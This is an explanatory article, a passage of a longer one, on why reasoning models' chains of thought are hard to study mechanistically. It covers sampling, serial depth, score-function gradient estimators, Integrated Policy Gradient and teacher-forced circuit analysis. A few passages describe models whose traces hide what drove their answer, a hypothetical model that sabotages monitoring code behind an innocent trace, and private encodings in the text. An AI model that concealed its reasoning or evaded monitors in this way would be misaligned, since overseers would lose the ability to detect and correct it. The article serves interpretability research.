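# Why it is hard to study mechanistically how a language model generates its chain of thought

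## What happens when a model writes out its reasoning, and what do mechanistic methods assume?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Since 2024, developers have trained many such models to write at length before they answer. The model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks it, sometimes drops it, and only then gives a result. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and the text they write before the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding which of its internal values cause which outputs. Most of its methods were developed for short prompts and a single predicted word. A model produces a reasoning trace through thousands of predictions, each partly random and each changing the input to the next, so these methods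 do not work on traces without modification.

### From prompt to trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. To produce each new token, it runs the network once over all the text so far, which is called a forward pass. The text enters as a list of vectors, one per token, and a stack of layers transforms them. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a small sub-network called an MLP works on each position separately. The values computed along the way are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

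A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already most likely. A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling and traced the incoherence of text sampled from the full distribution to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together have too much of the probability. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) defines top-p sampling as keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. The software rescales the probabilities of these tokens to sum to 1, draws one token at random, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass. This repeats until the model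 produces a token that marks the end.

Suppose that after a sentence ends, the only possible next tokens are "So", "Wait" and "Then", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. At temperature 0.6, they become 82, 15 and 3 percent. A top-p of 0.95 then removes "Then", because the first two cover 97 percent, and rescaling gives "So" 84 percent and "Wait" 16 percent. From the same text and activations, about one run in six will therefore sample "Wait" and go back to recheck earlier work, while the others continue.

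*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a study of which sentences in a trace matter most, used these two settings. Its main model was DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, an openly available reasoning model with 48 layers. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from a standard mathematics collection, then picked ten hard problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, so chance could easily change the outcome. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 20 in total, with an average length of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The sample is small, deliberately chosen and from one mid-sized model. Traces can also be far longer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models regularly need 128,000 tokens for difficult mathematics questions.

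The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so randomness adds up quickly in long traces. Even if the model gave its most likely token a probability of 99 percent at every step, it would choose that token at all 4,208 steps of a 4,208-token trace less than once in a billion billion runs.

### The text as the complete state

Only the text persists from one forward pass to the next. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write this as a recursion, Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text after k steps, M is the model together with its random sampling, and ⊕ means appending. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they may add one word to the board before each reset, so anything they need later has to be on the board.

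The software also stores a key-value cache of intermediate results that attention will need again, but only to save time. The prompt and the tokens written so far fully determine its contents, so an operator could delete the cache halfway through a trace, feed the text back in, and get the same probabilities for the next token.

Information inside the network moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, never down to earlier layers. A result that first appears in layer 40 can reach layer 41 at a later position through attention, but it can influence layer 1 only by affecting which token the model outputs. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a calculation with more successive steps than one pass can hold must therefore go through the written text.

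Other designs would loosen the bottleneck. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a network that feeds the top layer's entire hidden state back to the bottom at the next step, alongside the sampled token. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a milder change called "recurrent depth", running some of its layers repeatedly before emitting a token. This looping makes each pass deeper but, as *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out, it passes no extra hidden state from one token position to the next. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So the account above probably still describes the leading models, as far as their makers have disclosed how they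 work.

### Why reading the trace is not enough

The text carries everything forward, but a state only has to contain what the next step needs, so reading the text may not show what the model did. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term follows from the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs every earlier term to reach 42, but the list does not reveal the rule. A second program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtract ten from each number when reading it back, and work just as well, but anyone who took its numbers at face value would get every term wrong.

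This argument concerns what is possible and does not establish that language models use private codes. Levy and colleagues allow that training on human language may incline a model to use words in their ordinary sense. There is more direct evidence that traces leave things out. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They studied traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Across their full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the hint was present, a difference that a reader could not detect from a single trace.

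Some of the interest is practical. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind imagines a model that inserts a security flaw into critical monitoring code. The developers would need to know whether the model was scheming or merely confused, because the two cases call for completely different responses, and a scheming model might well write an innocent-looking trace. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026) also expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. They base this forecast on how well models reason without writing anything down and how far models can control what their traces contain, both of which they call imperfect proxies.

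### What the standard tools take for granted

Activation patching is the most direct way to test what an internal value does. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with two runs of the model, one on a clean input that gives the right output and one on a slightly altered ("corrupted") input that does not. For example, the clean input could be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Paris", and the corrupted input could replace the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, so that the model should predict "Rome". The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, replacing one activation with its value from the clean run, and measures how much the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome". If it rises a lot, the activation carried information that the answer depends on.

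The direction of the swap determines what it tests. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean values were necessary. The guide also recommends continuous measures, such as the difference between two logits, rather than relying on discrete ones. That is easy to do for a single predicted token but much harder for a trace that ends in a right or wrong answer.

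Attribution is meant to give a similar result with less computation. It estimates how much each activation contributed to the output, instead of swapping activations one at a time. The estimate often comes from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the activation changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every activation at once. Attribution graphs extend the idea by working back from the output through the layers, recording at each step which parts contributed to which.

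In much of this work, researchers try to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. In GPT-2, a small early language model, they have found circuits for choosing which person's name should complete a sentence and for judging whether one number is greater than another.

A single forward pass suits these tools well. The text is fixed and the same input always gives the same logits, so any change after a patch must come from the patch. Every operation between input and logits has a usable gradient. For a narrow task, the parts that matter may be few enough for a person to understand. Generating a trace disrupts all of these conditions.

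### Five difficulties

In a talk on *Thought Branches* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, Macar and colleagues listed five reasons why reasoning models are hard to interpret:

1. Serial depth: the answer comes at the end of thousands of forward passes, so the chain of successive steps behind it is far longer than any single pass could contain.
2. Randomness: the same prompt produces a different trace on each run, so any one trace is a single sample from the many that the model could have written.
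3. Discreteness: every pass ends in the choice of one whole token, so a small internal change either leaves the text as it was or replaces a word outright.
4. Non-differentiability: gradients do not pass through the choice of a token, so they cannot connect the final answer to the computation behind an earlier word.
5. Unit of analysis: it is unclear whether an explanation should deal in tokens, sentences, longer passages or components of the network.

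Google DeepMind's team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform about 100 successive steps in one pass, but about 100,000 over a trace of 1,000 tokens. By the same count, the 48-layer model in *Thought Anchors* can perform about 400,000 steps in an average trace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a finer unit, elementary arithmetic operations, to calculate an upper limit on the depth of a single pass. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the limit is 11,322 + 20·log₂T operations on a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 operations to the limit, whereas each additional token the model writes adds another pass.

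Depth on this scale especially undermines attribution graphs. They trace an output back through the layers, which makes sense only if higher layers never affect lower ones. This holds within a forward pass but not across passes, because the top layer helps choose a token that then enters the next pass at the bottom.

Researchers choose a unit of analysis partly to keep the number of possible interventions manageable. The *Thought Anchors* model has 40 attention heads in each of its 48 layers, so an average trace has about eight million head outputs to patch, not counting the MLPs. Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning steps. Macar and colleagues justify this choice by comparing the trace's role in a reasoning model to the role of activations in a forward pass. On this view, a researcher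 can intervene on sentences as others do on activations, then have the model rewrite the rest of the trace many times and compare the answers.

An invented but realistic example from Google DeepMind shows how the difficulties combine. A model working on a mathematics problem spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach, writes "Wait", and checks its work for five sentences. It then spends 40 sentences on another approach and states the right answer. After checking for another 15 sentences, it states the answer again and ends the trace.

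The forward pass that produced the final answer probably just copied it from the trace, so the pass that first produced the answer seems a better place to start. But even that pass may have only combined the last two sentences of working. The hard part could have been choosing the second approach, spotting the mistake in the first, or writing the "Wait" that led to the check. It is also unclear whether the 15 sentences of checking affected the answer.

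There is also no clean way to test these guesses by intervention. If a researcher edits a sentence and keeps everything after it, the model has to continue from text it would probably not have written. Letting the model rewrite the remainder avoids that, but the new text will probably be so different that the two traces are difficult to compare. The team thinks the problem is highly tractable and that too few people are working on it, but says it does not yet have a satisfying way to reverse-engineer the computation in its own example.

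## Why can a gradient not pass through a sampled token, and what can replace it?

Within one forward pass, backpropagation finds the gradient for each activation by multiplying the slopes of the operations between it and the output. Between passes, the software draws a token at random, an operation with no usable slope. But the average result of many draws does have a slope, and reinforcement learning researchers have long known how to estimate it.

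### Sampling as picking the largest noisy score

One way to draw a token is to add a separate random number to each logit and pick the token with the largest total:

y = argmaxⱼ (zⱼ + gⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the logit of token j, gⱼ is its noise, and argmax selects the token with the largest value. If each gⱼ comes from a standard Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. A computer can generate the noise as −log(−log u), where u is a uniform random number. This method is called the Gumbel-max trick. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) applies it at every position, which makes the whole text a deterministic function of the noise, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) stores the noise to replay it on an altered input.

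Suppose a model can sample only two tokens next, A and B. Their logits are equal, so each has a probability of one half. Rollouts from A reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for rollouts from B. In one draw, the noise is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, so A is sampled by a margin of 0.5.

Raising or lowering A's logit by 0.01 doesn't change which token is drawn. Lowering it by more than 0.5 changes the token to B, and the chance of success falls from 90 to 30 percent. The result of this draw is therefore a step function of the logit, and its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Because backpropagation multiplies derivatives, every activation in the pass that chose A gets a gradient of zero, even though choosing A over B raised the chance of success by 60 percentage points.

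### The average is smooth

Each draw has different noise, so the jump falls in a different place. If A's logit rises by 0.1, A wins about 52.5 percent of draws instead of 50, because B had been ahead by less than 0.1 in about 2.5 percent of them. The share of draws that A wins therefore changes smoothly with A's logit, even though no single draw has a useful slope.

Write p for the probability of A. The expected success rate J is then

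J = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

When p is one half, J is 0.6. The derivative of p with respect to A's logit is p(1 − p), or 0.25, and switching a draw from B to A raises the chance of success by 0.6, so the gradient of J is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Counting the flips gives the same result. Raising the logit by 0.1 switches 2.5 percent of draws from B to A, which raises the success rate by 0.025 × 0.6 = 0.015, or 0.15 per unit of logit.

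So the gradient is a property of the whole distribution of rollouts, not of any single trace. Averaging the slopes of individual draws does not recover it, because those slopes are all zero and the entire effect comes from changes in which token is sampled. With two tokens and known success rates, the gradient can be calculated directly. But Wang and Bui (2026) point out in *Beyond ReinMax* that the exact formula generally requires a separate evaluation of the outcome for every option. That already takes a lot of compute for one choice from a full vocabulary, and it is infeasible for thousands of choices in a row.

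### The score-function estimator

The way out is to rewrite the gradient as an average over draws that the model makes anyway. Let R(y) be the reward that follows token y, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is the sum of p(y)R(y) over all tokens, and only the probabilities depend on the logit z:

dJ/dz = Σ R(y) · dp(y)/dz

Sampling cannot estimate this sum yet, because its terms are not weighted by probability. But the derivative of a logarithm is d log p/dz = (dp/dz)/p, so dp/dz equals p · d log p/dz. Substituting this gives

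dJ/dz = Σ p(y) · R(y) · d log p(y)/dz = E[R(y) · d log p(y)/dz]

where E stands for the average over draws. To estimate the gradient, a researcher samples a token, observes the reward, and multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the token that came up. That log-probability comes from an ordinary forward pass, so backpropagation can handle it. Nothing requires a derivative of the reward or of the draw.

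Statisticians call d log p/dz the score, which gives the score-function estimator its name. In reinforcement learning, this estimator is called the policy gradient, or REINFORCE. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, give the softmax score for each token's logit as 1 if that token was sampled and 0 otherwise, minus the token's probability. In the example, the score for A's logit is 0.5 when A is drawn and −0.5 when B is drawn. If the reward is each branch's success rate, drawing A gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and drawing B gives 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15. Their average is the correct gradient, 0.15, but neither estimate is close to it, and B's has the wrong sign.

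Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the reward can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. The average estimate stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on which token was sampled, because the scores themselves average to zero. This follows from the fact that probabilities must sum to 1, so a change in a logit cannot make every token more likely at once. With a baseline of 0.6, the average success rate, a draw of A gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and a draw of B gives (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.15, so the estimate no longer varies with the draw.

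That clean result depends on knowing each branch's success rate. A real rollout ends in a right or a wrong answer, so the reward is 1 or 0 and there are four possible results:

| Token and answer | Share of rollouts | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 45% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A, wrong | 5% | 0 | −0.3 |
| B, right | 15% | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| B, wrong | 35% | 0 | 0.3 |

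Both columns average 0.15, but the standard deviation is 0.36 without the baseline and 0.19 with it. For a single choice between two tokens, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient takes about 570 rollouts without the baseline and 170 with it.

### Why longer traces make it noisier

The log-probability of a trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting estimator for a whole completion, written here with R for the reward and b for the baseline:

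gradient ≈ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | text so far)

A single final reward multiplies the score of every token, including tokens that had no effect on the result. The terms for these irrelevant tokens average to zero over many rollouts, but not in any one rollout. Li, Xu and colleagues compare the growth in variance to a random walk, in which each step adds a random push, and point out that a reward arriving only at the end scales the whole sum.

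Suppose the choice between A and B appears among 1,000 other tokens, each also an even choice between two options, but none of which affects the answer. Suppose also that a single component of the network raises one option's logit at every step. The true gradient for that component is still 0.15, but each irrelevant token adds 0.06 to the variance of the estimate. The standard deviation therefore rises from 0.19 to about 7.7, and the number of rollouts needed for the same precision rises from 170 to about 267,000.

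The variance is lower than this in real traces, because most tokens are close to certain. A token with a probability of 99 percent contributes about a twenty-fifth as much variance as an even choice. Li and colleagues exploit this by using the output probabilities to calculate the size of the score at each step and setting a separate baseline for each token position. With this method, training with 4 rollouts per problem matched the performance of training with 32 and used over 65 percent fewer tokens. Interpretability may not get the same benefit, because training can average out noise over many updates, whereas ranking thousands of components requires a reasonably accurate estimate for each.

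Estimating the value of an earlier choice also takes more rollouts when success is rare. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that the number needed grows as 1/P, where P is the probability that the later steps succeed. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) suggests how small P may become in a long task. In its model, a point counts as reached only if all its prerequisites succeed, each independently with the same probability. With 50 prerequisites at 90 percent each, P is about half a percent. By Li's scaling, an earlier choice then needs roughly a hundred times as many rollouts as one after which half of the rollouts succeed.

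### Differentiable substitutes for the draw

Another approach is to replace the draw with an operation that has a slope. The Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but replaces the argmax with a softmax that has its own temperature, so the output is a blend of tokens. In the draw above, where A was ahead by 0.5, a temperature of 1 gives a blend of 62 percent A and 38 percent B, and a temperature of 0.1 gives more than 99 percent A. The next pass receives the same blend of the two tokens' input vectors, or embeddings, so a gradient can pass through the whole chain. The drawback is that the model's input now contains blended tokens, which never occur in an ordinary trace.

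The straight-through estimator avoids this by using the real token in the forward pass and acting as if the draw had been the smooth softmax in the backward pass. A hybrid, straight-through Gumbel-softmax, also uses the real token in the forward pass but takes the gradient of the noisy blend in the backward pass. Wang and Bui describe straight-through estimators as having lower variance than REINFORCE and needing little compute, but as biased, which extra samples do not fix.

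The bias in the two-token example depends on how the network would respond to blends of the two embeddings, which it never receives in normal use. The backward pass uses the rate at which success changes as the embedding of A is blended slightly into that of B. If success falls in a straight line from 90 percent at A to 30 percent at B, the slope is 0.6 everywhere and the straight-through estimate is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is correct. If the network instead treats a slightly blended token like a pure one, success is flat near both ends and changes only in the middle. The slope at both pure tokens is then zero, and so is the estimate, although the correct value is still 0.15. If success follows 0.3 + 0.6w³, where w is the share of A in the blend, the estimate averages 0.225, which is 50 percent too high.

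Sources differ on whether lowering the temperature removes this bias from the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. Wang and Bui associate a lower temperature with low bias and high variance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, conclude that some bias remains at any temperature unless the model assigns all probability to one token. The flat case supports their conclusion, because at any temperature the backward pass uses the slope of the outcome at a pure token, which is always zero in that case.

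Zhu and colleagues instead replace the sampled token with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. This adds no noise, and the error is small when one token has nearly all the probability. The method suits their application, generating images in one step with models that concentrate on a few candidates at each position. It suits reasoning traces much less well, because researchers most want to explain the even choices between tokens. When the choice is between two tokens, the error is largest if they are equally likely, since the average then lies midway between their embeddings.

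Training with these methods can also be delicate. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses the Gumbel-softmax because it makes training more stable than the straight-through estimator does, but reports that lowering the temperature too quickly severely damages performance.

### What happens over thousands of steps

A differentiable substitute also has to carry the gradient back through every forward pass in the trace, so even a small magnification at each step compounds. *PWM* (2024), a study of simulated control tasks, gives the variance of such a gradient as proportional to the slope of one step raised to the power 2H, where H is the number of steps. With a slope of 1.01 per step and 4,208 tokens, the average trace length in *Thought Anchors*, that factor is about 10³⁶. With a slope of 0.99, the gradient nearly vanishes. This calculation only illustrates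 the danger, because a language model is not a simple chain of steps; attention connects each token directly to all later ones.

Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *PIPPS* when they tried to learn control policies by differentiating through simulated trajectories. The gradients became very large and their direction essentially random. They write that even millions of simulated trajectories would not have been enough to get accurate gradients, while score-function estimators got them from a few hundred. They attribute the failure to a chaos-like sensitivity to small changes, which builds up in long chains of nonlinear calculations.

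Ignoring the slopes inside the chain can work better than using them. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) shows why with a curve made by adding a sine wave to a shallow bowl. As the ripples get tighter, the slope at any one point is less informative about the shape of the bowl. Estimates that average such slopes get noisier, while the variance of estimates that use only the curve's height at random points stays the same.

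*Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the variance by normalizing the networks' weights, which limits how much each layer can magnify a change. This makes sense for training a new controller, but a researcher trying to explain an existing language model cannot use it, because the normalization would change the model under study.

All of these comparisons come from control problems or toy functions with continuous values. They give good reason to expect trouble from differentiating through a long trace, but they do not measure it in a language model. The score function still needs many samples, because its variance grows with every uncertain token.

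### A proposal for finding circuits across sampled traces

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) made the search for circuits systematic. A researcher chooses a behaviour, a dataset and a measure, then uses activation patching to find which units are involved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author, later proposed a way to extend circuit discovery from a single forward pass to whole sampled chains of thought.

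The proposal builds on a method for single passes called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Each connection j in the network gets a dial mⱼ between 0 and 1, which mixes its value on a clean input x with its value on a corrupted input x′:

vⱼ = mⱼ · vⱼ(x) + (1 − mⱼ) · vⱼ(x′)

When a connection's dial is at 1, the connection works normally, and at 0 it carries only the corrupted value. A loss D measures how much the altered model differs from the original. The researcher turns all the dials together from 0 to 1 in several stages, computes the gradient of the loss for every dial at each one, and averages each dial's gradients. Using several stages matters because a connection can have a gradient near zero at full strength and still have a large effect when removed.

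For sampled traces, the loss becomes an average over text that the altered model Hₘ writes, and the score function supplies its gradient:

∇L(m) = E[D · Σₜ ∇ log Hₘ(xₜ | text so far)]

At each setting of the dials, the researcher samples a batch of traces from the partly corrupted model, scores each trace, and multiplies the score by the gradient of the trace's log-probability. One backward pass per trace computes this gradient for every dial. The dials can control neurons, attention heads or learned features, and they can differ between steps, which would let a researcher study a component at a single step of the trace.

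The formula is complete if D depends only on the text, for example on whether the final answer is right. The proposal also allows D to compare the two models' outputs directly. D then changes with the dials, so the gradient needs a second term, the average of ∇D, which ordinary backpropagation can compute. Corruption is a harder problem, because every newly written token needs a corrupted counterpart. It is easy to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in a prompt, but it is unclear what should replace a "Wait" in the middle of a trace.

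Garriga-Alonso had not implemented the method when proposing it, partly because the fast software for sampling from open models does not make it easy to mix clean and corrupted activations, and the flexible software samples slowly.

A commenter thought the idea might work but worried that long chains contain too many "butterfly effects" for a gradient to approximate the real effects well. Garriga-Alonso replied that if the system is truly chaotic, there is no good way to estimate the average at all. This seems too strong, because chaos is a much bigger problem for the gradient than for the average. A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so 400 independent rollouts estimate it with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, however chaotic each rollout is.

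The other, more convincing reply is that the effects of neurons may be fairly orderly and only the estimate of the gradient erratic. Garriga-Alonso noted that Parmas and colleagues found policy gradients to be much less chaotic than gradients taken through the transitions, and suggested that it may be better still to avoid gradients and sample many rollouts with a neuron on and many with it off. In the two-token example, 100 rollouts in each condition would estimate the difference in success rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large effect, but each neuron would need its own experiment, and a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

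### Integrated Policy Gradient

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), a method that combines the same two ingredients. IPG scores individual components by their contribution to the outcome of a trace. It does not map the connections between components, so it produces a ranked list of them rather than a circuit.

Some of the components are single coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The researchers call these neurons. The others are features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct that vector by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 24,576 entries for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, and 65,536 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger general model. The researchers also ran some tests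 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model.

For each problem, the researchers sampled a group of 3 or 5 traces at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.8. A correctness check or a separate reward model scored each trace, and the group's average served as the baseline. The score of component i is

IPGᵢ = Σₜ (hₜᵢ − h′ₜᵢ) · average over α of E[A · ∂ log p(yₜ | text so far; h′ₜ + α(hₜ − h′ₜ)) / ∂hₜᵢ]

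Here hₜᵢ is the component's activation at step t, h′ₜᵢ is a reference value (usually zero), and A is the trace's reward relative to its group. The average over α uses ten points between the reference and the actual activation.

### How much of the effect IPG captures

IPG's formula includes effects through the text. If a component made "Wait" more likely, and traces with "Wait" at that point tended to succeed, the component gets credit. But the score at step t covers only effects through the token written at step t. An activation can also influence later tokens directly, because later passes read stored information from earlier positions through attention, and the formula omits this path. The omission may be modest here, since the interventions target middle-to-late layers (20 to 26 in Qwen and 22 to 28 in Llama), and few layers remain above them to carry information across positions.

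The paper's derivation and its scoring formula also differ in where the traces come from. The derivation shows that the components' scores add up to the full difference in expected reward between the original model and the reference. That result requires new traces from the altered model at every point along the path, as in Garriga-Alonso's proposal, but the scoring formula uses traces from the unmodified model and changes the activations only when it computes the gradients.

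The two-token example gives an idea of the size of the error. Suppose a component adds 2 to A's logit, raising A's probability from 50 to 88 percent. Removing the component lowers expected success by 0.6 × 0.38, or about 0.23. Averaging gradients along the path also gives 0.23 if the tokens at each point are sampled from the model at that point. If every token comes from the unmodified model, the result is 0.13, which is no better than using the gradient at the unmodified model alone. IPG is therefore best treated as a partial estimate of a component's effect on whole traces, and its usefulness has to be established by experiment.

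### What the IPG experiments found

Setting the top-ranked features to zero cut accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 63.0 to 28.8 percent, while removing random features cut it only to 59.8 percent. On a general instruction-following benchmark, removing the top-ranked features lowered the score only from 12.1 to 10.8. The top-ranked features therefore matter for mathematics, at least in this model.

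The researchers also strengthened components by multiplying their activations by a constant, such as 1.1. They tested accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500, AIME 2024 (a hard competition) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions):

| Model and benchmark | Unmodified (%) | Random neurons (%) | IPG neurons (%) | IPG features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 82.4 | 82.9 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
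| Qwen, MATH-500 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 24.8 | 26.8 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 85.9 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama, AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GPQA-Diamond | 23.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. On AIME, which has 30 questions, strengthening the neurons IPG picked in Qwen added three right answers, compared with two for random neurons. On GPQA with Llama, random neurons did slightly better than the ones IPG picked. Choosing the neurons with the largest activations matched IPG on AIME in both models.

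IPG's results also depend on the choice of reward. IPG raised Qwen's GPQA accuracy to 35.4 percent with the reward model. Accuracy reached only 26.8 percent, the same as with random neurons, when the reward just checked whether the answer was right. So Qwen's largest gain in the table depends on a graded score from another model, which gives more information than the right-or-wrong outcome that motivates the method.

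To test whether integration helps, the researchers compared IPG with the raw policy gradient, which uses only the slope at the actual activations, with all other settings the same. On MATH-500, the unmodified model scored 63.0 percent, strengthening neurons chosen by the raw gradient raised this to 64.6, and strengthening those chosen by IPG raised it to 65.8. On AIME, the corresponding scores were 10.0, 16.7 and 20.0 percent. The raw gradient therefore produced more than half of IPG's gain on each benchmark, and integration added the equivalent of six problems on MATH-500 and one on AIME. IPG also did better than the raw gradient with autoencoder features, but the evidence is thin.

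Three established attribution methods, applied to sampled traces with the text held fixed, also improved accuracy, reaching 64.0 to 64.8 percent on MATH-500. IPG's lead of one to two points is consistent with the idea that the outcome of the trace carries extra information, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the methods also differ in what they try to attribute.

The features are easy to recognize. One is most active during explicit arithmetic, such as "0.25 * 80", and another at phrases like "first step". They tend to be active at different stages of a solution. When neurons found in the Qwen model were strengthened in the DeepSeek model, its MATH-500 accuracy also rose, from 60.6 to 63.8 percent, which suggests that the two models share some mechanisms.

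A more direct test compares IPG's ranking with the effect of switching neurons off. The researchers set random groups of neurons to zero while the model wrote its solution, and kept the groups whose removal hurt accuracy most as a reference set. For Qwen, whose solutions averaged about 550 tokens, 31 percent of IPG's top neurons were in this set, compared with 6 percent for random choice and at most 9 percent for the three fixed-text methods. For the DeepSeek model, whose traces averaged about 4,000 tokens, IPG's overlap was 25 percent and the fixed-text methods did no better than chance. This is the best evidence that rewarding whole traces detects something that fixed-text attribution misses. Still, about seven in ten of IPG's top neurons were outside the reference set. Some of that disagreement may arise because a harmless neuron can enter the set by sharing a random group with an important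 one.

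## What can circuit analysis learn when the text is held fixed?

Researchers usually avoid the sampling problem by studying a trace after the model has written it. They save the sampled text and feed it back into the model in a single forward pass, a procedure called teacher forcing. This recovers the activations and next-token probabilities at every position. Because the text is now fixed, researchers can pick any token, such as a "Wait" halfway through, and study it with the standard tools as a single deterministic prediction.

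### Two routes to the answer

A component of the network can influence the final answer in two ways. It can change later predictions even when the tokens already written stay the same, which is its fixed-text effect. It can also have a through-text effect by changing which tokens the model writes, because later passes take those tokens as input.

Write p(y) for the probability that the model produces the reasoning y, and r(y) for the probability that it then gives the right answer. Let p′ and r′ be the same quantities with the component switched off. The component's total contribution to the success rate J is

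J − J′ = Σ (p(y) − p′(y)) · r(y) + Σ p′(y) · (r(y) − r′(y))

The sum containing p(y) − p′(y) is the through-text effect, and the sum containing r(y) − r′(y) is the fixed-text effect.

Suppose an attention head raises the probability of "Wait" at one point in a trace from 10 to 40 percent and does nothing else. Traces with the "Wait" reach the right answer 80 percent of the time, and traces without it 50 percent, so the head raises the success rate from 53 to 62 percent. If a researcher switches the head off in a finished trace that contains the "Wait", the probability of the final answer doesn't change, because the "Wait" is still in the text and later passes still take it as input. The test therefore misses the head's effect on the success rate.

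The researcher would find the head by analyzing the "Wait" token itself, since switching the head off lowers that token's logit by about 1.8 relative to the alternatives. Fixed-text analysis can explain any chosen token, given the text before it. But the researcher has to know which token to choose, and the analysis does not show how much that token mattered.

### Three decisions in a logic puzzle

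In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) chose which tokens to analyze by looking for uncertainty. Their models solve puzzles that consist of facts, written as single letters, and rules for deriving new facts. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write each inference in a compact notation. For instance, one line applies rule 2 to the proven facts F and K and adds E to the list of proven facts.

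The researchers fed correct solutions to four models by teacher forcing and recorded the probability of each token. Most tokens had a probability close to 1. Three decisions accounted for most of the uncertainty: which proven fact to use, whether to stop adding facts, and which rule to apply. The puzzles are not trivial for these models. Qwen3-8B gets about 65 percent of the inference steps right, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets about 50 percent.

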